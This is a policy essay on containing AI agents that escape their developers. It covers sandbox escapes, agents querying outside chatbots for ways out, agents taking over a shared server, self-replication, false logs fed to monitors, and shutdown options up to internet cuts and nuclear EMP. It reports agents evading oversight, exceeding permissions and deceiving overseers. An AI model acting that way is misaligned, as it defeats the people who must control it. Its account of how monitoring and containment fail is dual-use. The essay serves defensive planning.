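In its 2025 playbook, Apollo Research recommends limiting three things before anything goes wrong: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context means where people use a system and for what, such as writing a water company's letters or running its pumps. Affordances are what the system can access and use, including an internet connection, a payment card or extra copies of itself. Permissions cover what it may do without asking. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a company's bank statements but need a person's approval to make a payment.

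Apollo's main argument for this approach is that companies can use it today, without anyone first working out how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, or whether its goals are right.

These limits also affect how much responders would have to do. If an agent has no way to pay for anything and no internet access, responders don't need to ask cloud providers whether it has rented machines. If its passwords expire after an hour, a copied password that responders miss will soon be much less useful to it.

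A cap on outgoing data can have a large effect too. Suppose a model's parameters take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits.

- At 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes
- At 10 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

If staff noticed the transfer after three hours, they would be too late in the first case and would have more than a week to spare in the second.

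A company can be wrong about what its agents can reach, as Anthropic and OpenAI both were, so any list of their tools and access is unverified until somebody has tested it by trying to break out. Commercial pressure also works against limits on agents, because an agent is less convenient if it asks before every purchase. A hacking test is meaningless unless the agent has hacking tools, so the network around the test has to provide most of the protection.

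### Stopping an agent and keeping the evidence

To stop an agent, a developer's staff can end one run, cancel the agent's passwords, suspend a customer's account, turn off a function such as web browsing, or withdraw a model from everyone. Each step affects a different number of people, and a company that has prepared only the last of these will hesitate to use it.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask for mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and for a written policy that sets a response for each scenario and enforces it automatically where possible. According to Johnson, the agencies also want "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. Such a policy might require any hacking test to end as soon as an agent contacts an unapproved address. With that rule in place, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to make the decision on 27 June.

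Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that ordinary incident response works poorly when nobody can observe an AI system's reasons for acting. Staff who cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend everything unnecessarily. The institute's framework therefore assesses whether people can see what an AI system is doing and whether they can contain it.

Johnson reports that the agencies want executives, once they know the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executives should be more involved in restarting a project or withdrawing a product that millions of people use. But the engineer on shift should be able to pause any test alone, without waking an executive first, and only an executive should be able to overrule that decision.

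Stopping an agent can also destroy the evidence of what it did. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, and discarding a single-use machine erases everything on it. Companies that follow the advice on single-use machines therefore have to send their logs, as the agent works, to a separate store that the agent cannot alter.

Investigators need more evidence than they would after an ordinary hack, including the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, every command it issued, the passwords it held and the exact version of the model. Without the instructions, for instance, they could not tell whether the agent acted on its own or an attacker hijacked it. Where possible, responders should disconnect the machine from the network but leave it running, which stops the agent from reaching anyone and preserves the contents of the machine's memory. If they can't do that, they should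 stop the agent and accept the loss of evidence.

### Deciding when to restart

Practice 7 is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened when OpenAI resumed testing in July. A company should check that it has closed the route the agent used, and look for other routes and anything the agent left behind.

*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) asks whether the company that lost control should make this decision alone. The article describes a small escape on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from inside a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the live internet. The model reached a public chatbot anyway, sent a trial question that worked, and then sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues about the author, and the other four asked for ways to get online or out of the sandbox. The questions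 did little obvious harm, but they showed that OpenAI still had a gap in a sandbox after a summer spent looking for such gaps.

The agencies encourage companies to use outside auditors, and a better rule could build on that. If an agent has affected another organisation, the developer should not restart the same kind of test until an outsider has tried and failed to escape from the repaired environment. This would delay some research, though probably by days rather than months.

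It would also require enough qualified auditors. Johnson describes critics who think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should work with established security firms. Security firms are better placed to check the servers, but METR knows more about why an agent might try to get past them.

### What only a cloud provider can do

An agent that leaves its developer's network has to run on somebody else's computers. If it rents them from a cloud provider, the provider can take steps that the developer cannot. It can identify the customer from payment details and login records, find other accounts that share those details, and suspend an account in every data centre at once. It can also isolate a machine from the network without shutting it down, and save a copy of its disk for investigators.

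The provider may know little about what is happening inside the machine. Customers encrypt their data, and some processors encrypt a machine's memory so that even the provider's staff cannot read it. From outside, an escaped agent sending thousands of requests can look much like a busy online shop. If the customer rented through a reseller, the provider may not know who the customer is. The provider therefore depends on the developer to tell it which machines to look for, and the developer needs the provider to disconnect them.

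Sometimes the cloud provider also has to switch off the model. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude through its own cloud service. If an agent were using Claude that way, Anthropic might have to ask Amazon to block the agent's access.

Under US privacy law, a provider may generally share a customer's account records with another company, but cannot volunteer them to the government unless an exception applies, such as an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. An agent that was stealing passwords but not endangering anyone could fall outside that exception, so a provider might call the developer before it called the FBI. Police can make the provider preserve its records for 90 days while they seek a court order.

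Several proposals would bring providers into the response earlier, but none covers everything they would need to do. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with hacking. An AI agent using a stolen American account would not have triggered either duty. The EU already makes cloud providers send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, but this mainly covers problems with the provider's own service. Wasil and colleagues wanted emergency plans to list phone numbers for computing companies, and Sobel's amendment would give British data centres a secure line to a minister.

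Ortega wants a government agency to coordinate containment. The agency would be most useful in incidents that involve several providers, where somebody has to track which machines are still running.

NIST is still working out who should do what in an AI incident. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. That list omits cloud providers, although some are also developers or deployers. The slides for a talk at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal reports to a designated authority. Both are useful, but a developer whose agent is out of control on rented machines also needs the phone number of someone who can disconnect those machines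 that night.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a Californian developer is testing a coding agent on a Saturday evening. The agent gets out of its sandbox and uses a stolen password to rent machines from a large American cloud provider and a small British one. The software that connects the model to its tools now runs on the rented machines but still sends every request to the model on the developer's servers.

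| Time in California | Event | Who must know | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | A monitor flags the test | Engineer on shift | The same engineer | The engineer stops the run |
| 20:30 | Requests to the model continue from outside | Developer's incident lead and duty executive | Incident lead | Staff who operate the model block the requests |
| 20:45 | Logs show rented machines in two countries | CISA and Britain's NCSC | Duty executive | The developer calls CISA, which calls the NCSC |
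| 21:00 | The American provider receives a call | Its security desk | Its duty manager | Its engineers isolate the machines and save copies |
| 22:00 | The British provider receives a call | Its on-call engineer and the NCSC | The provider's manager | The on-call engineer does the same |
| 23:00 | Logs show whose password and data the agent took | The account's owner and other victims | The developer's incident lead | The developer warns them, and they change their passwords |
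| Sunday | Responders check for remaining machines | Both providers and both agencies | The developer and both providers together | Each provider searches for linked accounts |
| Later that week | The developer wants to resume testing | Executives and an outside auditor | Executives, with the auditor's agreement | Engineers repair and retest the sandbox |

The developer's best opportunity comes at 20:30, when it can on its own stop the agent in both countries by blocking the requests. The software stays on the rented machines with whatever passwords it has collected, so the providers still have to clean up, but they no longer have to chase a running agent.

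The call to the American provider could easily take longer than the technical work. The duty manager has to check that the caller really is the developer, because an impostor could invent an emergency to knock a competitor offline. The provider then finds that the stolen account belongs to a chain of dental clinics, so suspending it would also shut down their appointment system. The provider would do better to isolate only the machines started after the theft, which it can identify from its records.

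It is 06:00 on Sunday in Britain when the second call comes. The developer has never dealt with the small provider, which may have only a web form for reporting abuse. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation across borders has to come early enough to allow joint containment, although reporting rules vary widely between countries. The developer should therefore call CISA at 20:45, without waiting for its own attempts to reach someone to fail. The NCSC probably has a better chance than the developer of waking the right person. It could only ask the provider to disconnect the machines, though a small company would be unlikely to refuse.

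Police would use a separate channel under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty to which both countries belong. Its members keep contacts on duty day and night and can ask one another to preserve computer records. Such a request would protect the evidence in Britain but would not switch anything off.

On Sunday, the responders compare the machines in the developer's logs with those the providers found. If the logs show 14 machines and the providers have isolated only 12, the emergency continues. OpenAI was late to discover one more version of its research model, which is a good reason to do this check carefully.

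### If the agent has copied the model

Now suppose the agent had copied the model's parameters to the British machines before the alarm. No agent is known to have done this outside an experiment, but it would change almost every step of the response.

The developer's block at 20:30 would still stop the agent in the United States, but not in Britain, where the agent would no longer need the developer's servers. The developer would also stop receiving records of what the agent was doing in Britain, and a tired incident lead could take the lack of new log entries as a sign that the block had worked. The small British provider would then be the only organisation that could stop the agent, and it would not hear about the problem for another hour and a half.

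If the agent had also moved a copy to a third provider, that provider would have no reason to suspect its customer, and nobody would know to call it. The developer could warn all the large cloud companies and describe the hardware its model needs. This might work for a frontier model, which needs many expensive processors, but many legitimate customers rent the same ones. If the copy were running on a privately owned machine, there would be no provider to call.

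The disk copies that the British provider saved for investigators would now be dangerous too, because they would contain the model itself and anyone who stole them could run it. The developer would probably want them destroyed, and the police would want to keep them. Somebody should decide in advance what happens to such copies, since a small hosting company is poorly equipped to keep a frontier model secure.

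### Organisations under attack

An organisation under attack by an AI agent cannot wait for the developer to notice. CISA's latest advice for such organisations is *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November and circulated on 1 December. It concerns human attackers who use AI agents to automate hacking. CISA had dealt with numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators.

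The attackers work faster and hit more targets, but they use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, so CISA recommends mostly standard defences. Organisations should connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, and divide their networks so that one intrusion does not expose everything. To detect automated intrusions, they should watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. They should keep their logs on a separate system that intruders cannot alter.

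The most valuable advice, from CISA, is to designate people with the authority to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". CISA also wants organisations to rehearse saving copies of disks and memory. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that Canadian officials had seen attackers gain privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. At that speed, a company that needs a management meeting before it can disconnect a server would often act too late.

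The FBI announced its own six-step programme, Countershift, on 1 December. Its aims include faster responses and simpler reporting, according to the bureau's director, Kash Patel (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Outside help may be scarce in the meantime. Greig cites incident-response firms that saw 30% to 100% more breaches in the previous month than a year earlier.

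CISA's advice would work about as well against an agent that had escaped from a test as against a criminal, and in the first few hours a victim probably couldn't tell which it was facing. But the advice doesn't include finding and contacting the escaped agent's developer, who can often end the attack with a single command.

Another critic of the October guidance, Parnes (2026), argued in a 3 December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The complaint is largely fair. The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for their reports, but they wrote the practices for developers and made them voluntary, so victims cannot enforce them. The moderator of the German wiki, for example, could not have used the guidance to find out whose agents were spamming the site.

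The table could also mislead a company because it lists reporting as the last stage, after recovery. NIST, NSA and CISA say companies should consult the practices throughout an incident, but a hurried team might read the stages as a sequence and warn victims only after restarting its own work.

A developer's first notice to a victim can be short. It should state when the agent was active, which accounts and files it touched, what it may have left behind, and whether it is still running. It should also name someone who can read the logs and answer questions. Developers can send what they have and correct it later, even though they may not know all this for days and their lawyers may worry about admitting fault. Waiting two weeks to send a thorough report gives others time to use the victim's passwords, whereas changing them in response to a mistaken warning takes an afternoon.

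## Containing an AI that has spread across networks

If a developer and its cloud providers know where an AI agent is running, they can shut it down one machine at a time. If thousands of copies were running on computers without their owners' knowledge, no company could quickly find them all. Governments would have to consider cutting off whole networks or even electricity, which would also harm people who had nothing to do with the AI.

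### Could an AI spread that far?

So far, AI models have spread themselves only in experiments. Euronews (2026) described tests by the American group Palisade Research in which models broke into computers with planted security flaws, copied themselves and used the copies to attack more machines. Shutting down one of those computers would not have stopped the copies on the others.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year AI could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Many security experts were unconvinced. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported doubts that such a botnet was feasible, and according to CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), experts thought familiar security measures could largely control the threat.

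The sceptics' best argument is that frontier models are probably too large to move around a monitored company network unnoticed, a point experts made to Live Science in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In October, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) argued that much smaller models might soon spread across household devices and be hard to shut down, though their numbers might take days to double. Ciaran Martin found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in this, as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the likelihood was unknown but "not zero".

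For now, the models that could do the most damage are the hardest to copy unnoticed, and models small enough to run on a cheap television are much less capable. Planners can't count on this lasting, because small models keep improving.

A slow spread would give responders some time, but not as much as it seems. Suppose the number of copies doubled every three days. One copy would become about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two. To stop the number from rising, responders would have to clean about a fifth of the infected machines every day:

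- Daily growth: 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26
- Share to remove each day: 1 − 1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 21%

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes different kinds of containment for accidental and adversarial incidents. An accidental incident results from interactions between systems, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. In an adversarial incident, an AI intentionally undermines human control.

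Gruetzemacher recommends handling accidents with circuit breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a safety reading goes out of range. Breaking the connection is usually enough in an accident, because nothing is trying to restore it. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

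An adversary would look for a way around the breaker, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalation instead. Responders would first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and shut down infrastructure only if that failed. Each step would need more senior authorisation and would stay in force until responders had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher borrows this from the escalation ladders of Cold War nuclear strategy, but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate.

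Both kinds of containment have three classes, depending on how much infrastructure the response would disrupt.

| Class | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, limits on how fast systems can act, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools used against the agent | The developer or the data centre's operator |
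| 1: serious restriction | Emergency orders from regulators, dividing up national networks, emergency control of computing power | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, a coordinated international response | National authorities |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting the links between their infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm | The highest political level |

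Gruetzemacher specifies the decision level only for Class 2, so the other two entries in the last column are inferred from how far the measures reach. With a circuit breaker, officials would make the decision when they set the trigger, perhaps years before the incident.

Circuit breakers are already appearing in Class 0. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Circuit breakers are much harder to justify in Class 2, where a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher mostly agrees, but allows for automatic breakers with extreme thresholds in case an AI has already crippled people's ability to respond. Gruetzemacher also suggests that the people who control infrastructure might need a standing instruction to shut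 it down if nobody can reach them. This seems dangerous because an ordinary communications failure could trigger a shutdown.

The classes also leave a gap. Class 0 covers measures up to a single data centre, and Gruetzemacher expects anything larger to need much broader measures, because the AI would probably be widely distributed by then. But stopping an agent on 14 rented machines at two providers would require action by more than one company, without restricting a region's network. Incidents of that size seem the most likely to reach a government, so a usable plan needs a step for them.

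Under Gruetzemacher's rule, governments should move up a class when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the containment would cause. Governments that counted only the damage already done would act too late. If an AI had caused $1 billion of damage and the total was doubling daily, a government would wait about a week for the damage to reach the $100 billion that a shutdown would cost. Officials should compare the cost of a shutdown with the harm it could still prevent.

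Speed matters most just after a capable AI has escaped. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which the AI still depends on computers that responders can identify, before it has set up copies elsewhere. A Class 0 measure taken in the first hour might work where a Class 1 measure taken a week later might fail.

### When nobody can tell which kind of incident it is

In early July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over the shared server they were using as a message board. The case was unclear, but it looks like an accidental incident in Gruetzemacher's sense, in which agents begin to coordinate without anyone planning it.

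OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the test, much as the framework recommends for an accident, and the agents soon escaped again. If OpenAI had treated the incident as adversarial, it would have kept the test off until someone had verified that the agents could not escape another way.

Experts still disagreed about the cause months later. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) quoted Vishal Misra of Columbia University as saying the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". Other researchers found it increasingly plausible that an AI could pursue its own agenda. Responders cannot settle that disagreement quickly, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the paper does not explain how to tell the two kinds of incident apart.

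Developers don't need to decide whether a suspicious test is accidental or adversarial if they stop every such test automatically, as they would for an accident, and restart it only with the checks they would require for an adversary. The paper supports part of this approach, since it recommends restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" even after an accident. Treating an accident as adversarial would delay a developer's testing by a few days, whereas treating an adversarial incident as an accident led to the attack on Hugging Face.

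Automatically dividing up the national network to contain an AI would be reckless. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, several airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, and prompted fears of an AI doomsday. Officials said neither hostile governments nor criminal hackers were responsible. The cause seems to have been hurried efforts to fix security flaws that AI had found, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*. An automatic split would have made the outages worse and stopped companies from downloading fixes. Automatic action is therefore best limited to a developer's own tests and systems, where a mistake harms few outsiders, and a person should decide on anything larger.

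### Cutting the power

Cutting off a data centre's electricity sounds like the simplest way to stop an AI. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, put it last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

1. The developer or the company using the AI detects a problem and monitors it.
2. They or a cloud provider disconnect it and cancel its passwords.
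3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. The authorities compel network companies to disconnect the building.
6. A utility or the government cuts it off from the electricity grid.

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which someone might want to take the last step. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts taking payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't control the adapted agent or shut it down.

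Cutting grid power to data centres might not stop the AI, because they have backup supplies, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The authorities would also struggle to order the cut quickly within the law. The cut would be pointless if the AI could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone could detect it and issue an order. Colgan and colleagues conclude that grid disconnection is at best a weak backstop.

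The data centre's own engineers matter more than the power company because they can also switch off the generators and batteries. A plan should include their phone numbers.

The white paper also warns against assuming that the earlier steps would fail independently. An adversarial AI would have reason to make them fail together, for example by both deceiving the people who would order a shutdown and feeding them false monitoring data. This is a good reason to give data centres a way to confirm a shutdown order without relying on the computers being shut down.

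### RAND's three global options

If an AI had spread around the world, closing individual buildings would probably not be enough. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that people discussing this situation "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of these options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. It assumes an extreme case, in which the AI is an imminent, catastrophic threat to human wellbeing and the survival of the US government.

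Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tools that would spread from computer to computer to fight the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

It is difficult to build a tool that can defeat a rogue AI and still be controlled. A hunter AI, built to attack the rogue one, might lose if it were tightly restricted and could become a second rogue AI if it were not. Its one advantage would be that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Another option is digital vermin, programs that clog computers so that the rogue AI can't use them. Vermeer regards a built-in off switch for the vermin as desirable but optional, because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without a switch, however, the vermin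 would keep clogging computers after the emergency, including those of hospitals and banks.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are the most likely of the three options to work, though they are highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, one of the study's peer reviewers, would use them mainly to neutralise the AI after something else had contained it, because they can't immediately cut off its power or network access.

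Governments could use an **internet shutdown** to try to stop the AI from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. They could disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks or the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or they could physically disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet.

Engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of many of its parts, and no single organisation can turn it off. Vermeer finds that disrupting traffic would require control over most of the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States. Shutting down the domain name system, the internet's directory, might be easier because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, it would take about a day for most lookups to fail, because many other computers keep copies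 of the directory's records, and a capable AI might not need the directory at all. Physically disconnecting everything would be impossible in the time available, because there are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables.

A partial shutdown could still slow the AI down, but it would do severe harm because banks, emergency services and factories all depend on the internet. The faulty software update of 2024, which Ortutay recalls, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals even though the internet kept working. Vermeer also points out that a shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

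**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse** would come from nuclear warheads detonated in space. The pulse creates high voltages in wires, which can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. The aim would be to destroy the equipment the AI runs on.

Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

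150,000,000 km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

Nobody could be sure of the effect of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse without trying it. A metal-clad building without windows would reduce the field inside tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The pulse might therefore do more harm to the electricity supply that people depend on than to the AI's processors. To other nuclear powers, the detonation would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, which seems to understate these problems.

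The study suggests combining the options in layers, starting with AI tools, then adding an internet shutdown, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But the layers would interfere with one another. A hunter AI needs a network to reach its targets, so an internet shutdown would cut it off from them, and a pulse could disable the data centres it was running in. A government would have to choose an order in advance and accept that each step might stop the previous one from working.

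Vermeer finds that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention is therefore essential. The study excludes local measures, such as dividing up a network or cutting power to one data centre. Its findings apply to the situation after those measures have failed, which is a strong reason to use them early.

### When to lift containment

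Responders who had contained a widespread AI would be under enormous pressure to reconnect everything, because each extra day without a network would cause financial losses and probably deaths. But if they reconnected while working copies of the AI remained, most of the harm caused by the shutdown would have been for nothing.

It is very hard to prove that no copies remain. Suppose a million computers might be infected, and investigators check 10,000 of them at random and find nothing. They could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 of the million carried a copy:

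3 ÷ 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 300

One surviving copy might be enough for the AI to spread again. The calculation also assumes that investigators would recognise every copy they saw, which is doubtful if the AI was trying to hide. An adversarial AI still running inside its isolated network might also try to persuade or deceive the people removing it.

Gruetzemacher identifies one way that is nearly certain to contain the AI, which is to leave the old networks and computers disconnected for good and replace them. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do this unless the incident had come close to destroying humanity. Replacing them would take years and need factories that might also be out of action.

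A more realistic approach is to replace a harmful measure with a less harmful one. In Gruetzemacher's example, a government that had cut the electricity to stop an AI could disconnect the networks before restoring power. Hospitals would then have light and refrigeration while the AI remained contained. Responders could later reconnect networks one region at a time, with each data centre in safe mode, and watch for renewed activity before moving to the next region.

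Recovery can begin before the AI is fully neutralised, although it will be slower. Gruetzemacher's priorities are government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. These depend on one another, since a supermarket can't restock if it can't pay its suppliers, and grid operators need communications to restart power stations safely. Planners therefore have to specify the order in which to restore services, and keep some communications and payment systems separate enough to work while the main networks are down.

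Gruetzemacher judges a recovery not only by its speed but also by whether it preserves people's ability to change course later and avoids concentrating power. For example, a government might restore services within a week by putting all communications under one ministry, but then refuse to give up that control.

### Resilience as a way of making shutdown possible

Leaders might refuse to order a shutdown that could kill a great many people, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to invest in resilience, including backup supplies of food, medicine and power, before any incident. These preparations would make leaders more likely to order a shutdown, which might deter an AI considering a takeover.

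The early part of the argument is persuasive, because officials can order a cheaper shutdown on weaker evidence. Suppose a national shutdown would cost $1 trillion and prevent $1 trillion of damage. Officials should then order it only if the chance that the threat is real is above 50%, according to the formula C ÷ (C + L), where C is the cost of a false alarm and L is the loss prevented. If better preparation cut the cost to $100 billion, they could act at about 9%.

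At the 9% threshold in that example, about 10 out of 11 shutdowns would be unnecessary. The arithmetic might still justify them, but the public would not tolerate many, and limits on a president's power to order one would matter even more. A human attacker or an AI might also fake an incident to make a country switch off its own infrastructure.

The claim about deterrence is weaker. It assumes an AI that plans far ahead, knows about the preparations and gives up when its chances look poor. The agents of 2026 were trying to finish hacking tasks and gave no sign of weighing a national response. Circuit breakers don't deter accidents, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. The paper also notes that an AI that expected to be replaced soon might take big risks, since it would have little to lose.

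Gruetzemacher also wants resilience against incidents that would otherwise be impossible to recover from. Robots could have hardware that requires regular authorisation from computers under human control. Power stations could have physical off switches that no hacker could bypass, and could require two people on site to restart them. The principle is that even a superintelligent AI can't break the laws of physics or mathematics, so engineers should make control depend on those laws where they can.

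*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that hardening, if it worked, would also protect against open-weight models and people who misused a powerful AI. It would be a huge undertaking, however. Experts would first have to list every assumption on which human control depends, and Gruetzemacher admits it is unclear who could manage the work. Hardening would also do little to stop an AI that persuaded engineers with the necessary access to help it.

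Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable because it does not require slowing AI development. Yet the same paper reports that no state has acted on research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Preparedness tends to be underfunded because nobody sees the disasters it prevents. In RAND's crisis exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before the crisis, which suggests that officials would regret not having prepared.

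Resilience is worth paying for mainly because most of it would be useful even if no AI ever escaped. A hospital with a month of medicines and a tested generator is safer in a hurricane, a cyberattack or an outage caused by a faulty software update. Governments can start with these preparations without settling how likely an AI takeover is.

### Acting with other countries

An AI that had spread across borders could survive in any country that didn't act. If nine countries cleaned their networks and a tenth did not, copies could return as soon as the nine reconnected. Each government would also have a reason to wait, since the first to close its data centres would lose business while its rivals kept theirs running. A simultaneous shutdown would reduce both problems, but governments would need to agree on when to shut down, which systems to include and what evidence to require.

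Gruetzemacher says one of the paper's biggest limitations is that it does not discuss international coordination. Without cooperation, a government might have to act on computers in another country and violate that country's sovereignty. Vermeer also supports coordination, having looked for actions the United States could take alone and found few that would work. Vermeer concluded that planning with partners beforehand could make better local, regional and national responses possible.

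Chatham House recommends keeping draft agreements ready for a crisis. Its precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are chemicals used in cooling. An American-led draft had been ready for years before a deal was politically possible. For AI, governments would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language beforehand, and leave disputes over enforcement and sovereignty until later. The agreement would have separate parts, so that governments could use only those that fitted the crisis.

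The Kigali Amendment shows that a ready draft saves time on writing, but reaching agreement took years, and responders to a spreading AI might have days. The amendment also built on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty with working institutions, and AI has no equivalent. The parts that governments postponed would be the hardest in an emergency, because asking another country to shut down its data centres raises questions of sovereignty.

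Chatham House's more modest proposals could work faster. International bodies could write emergency protocols without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could write one for AI incidents that disrupt financial markets. AI companies could agree on red lines that, if crossed, would lead them all to shut down models or install security fixes at the same time. Allied countries' AI security institutes could form rapid-response teams, much as the World Health Organization brings together medical experts during an outbreak.

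A team of allies would not include China, where an escaped AI could find a great deal of computing power. Chatham House also recommends emergency channels between decision-makers, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A country would need such a channel before taking any measure that affected a rival's networks, because a sudden failure of cables or internet routing could easily look like the start of a war, especially if the country responsible said it was only fighting an AI.

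The first message on that channel would have to be something the rival government could check. It could list a few infected computers in the rival's own country, describe how to recognise the AI, and state which networks the sender was about to disconnect and for how long. The sender might hesitate because the message could reveal security flaws that its spies were using, and the receiver might suspect a trick. Technical staff on both sides could reduce the suspicion by exchanging small, harmless reports in ordinary times, so that they were used to communicating before either side had to send a warning about an AI.

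Countries that shut down their networks simultaneously would need to stay in contact until the end of the response. A country that reconnected early, because its economy was suffering or it had checked fewer machines, could infect the others again. Any agreement on simultaneous shutdown should therefore specify what each country must verify before it reconnects, and who else can see the results.

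## What crisis exercises have shown

No government has had to choose between these measures in a real emergency, but some officials have practised in tabletop exercises. They generally had no plan for the simulated crisis, so the exercises show more about what officials would lack than about whether any particular plan would work.

### An attack that nobody could attribute

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the most detailed public example. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. An expert briefed the players, a facilitator in the role of National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the players considered options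 their imaginary staff had drawn up.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

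In every run, the players argued about who was behind the attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A president could hardly ask for that help while mobilising against China.

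The players therefore looked for steps they could take regardless of who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These are sensible first moves, for the same reason that responders should at first treat a hijacked agent and a runaway one the same way. But players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive, even disruptive, measures. In a real incident, that uncertainty could last for weeks.

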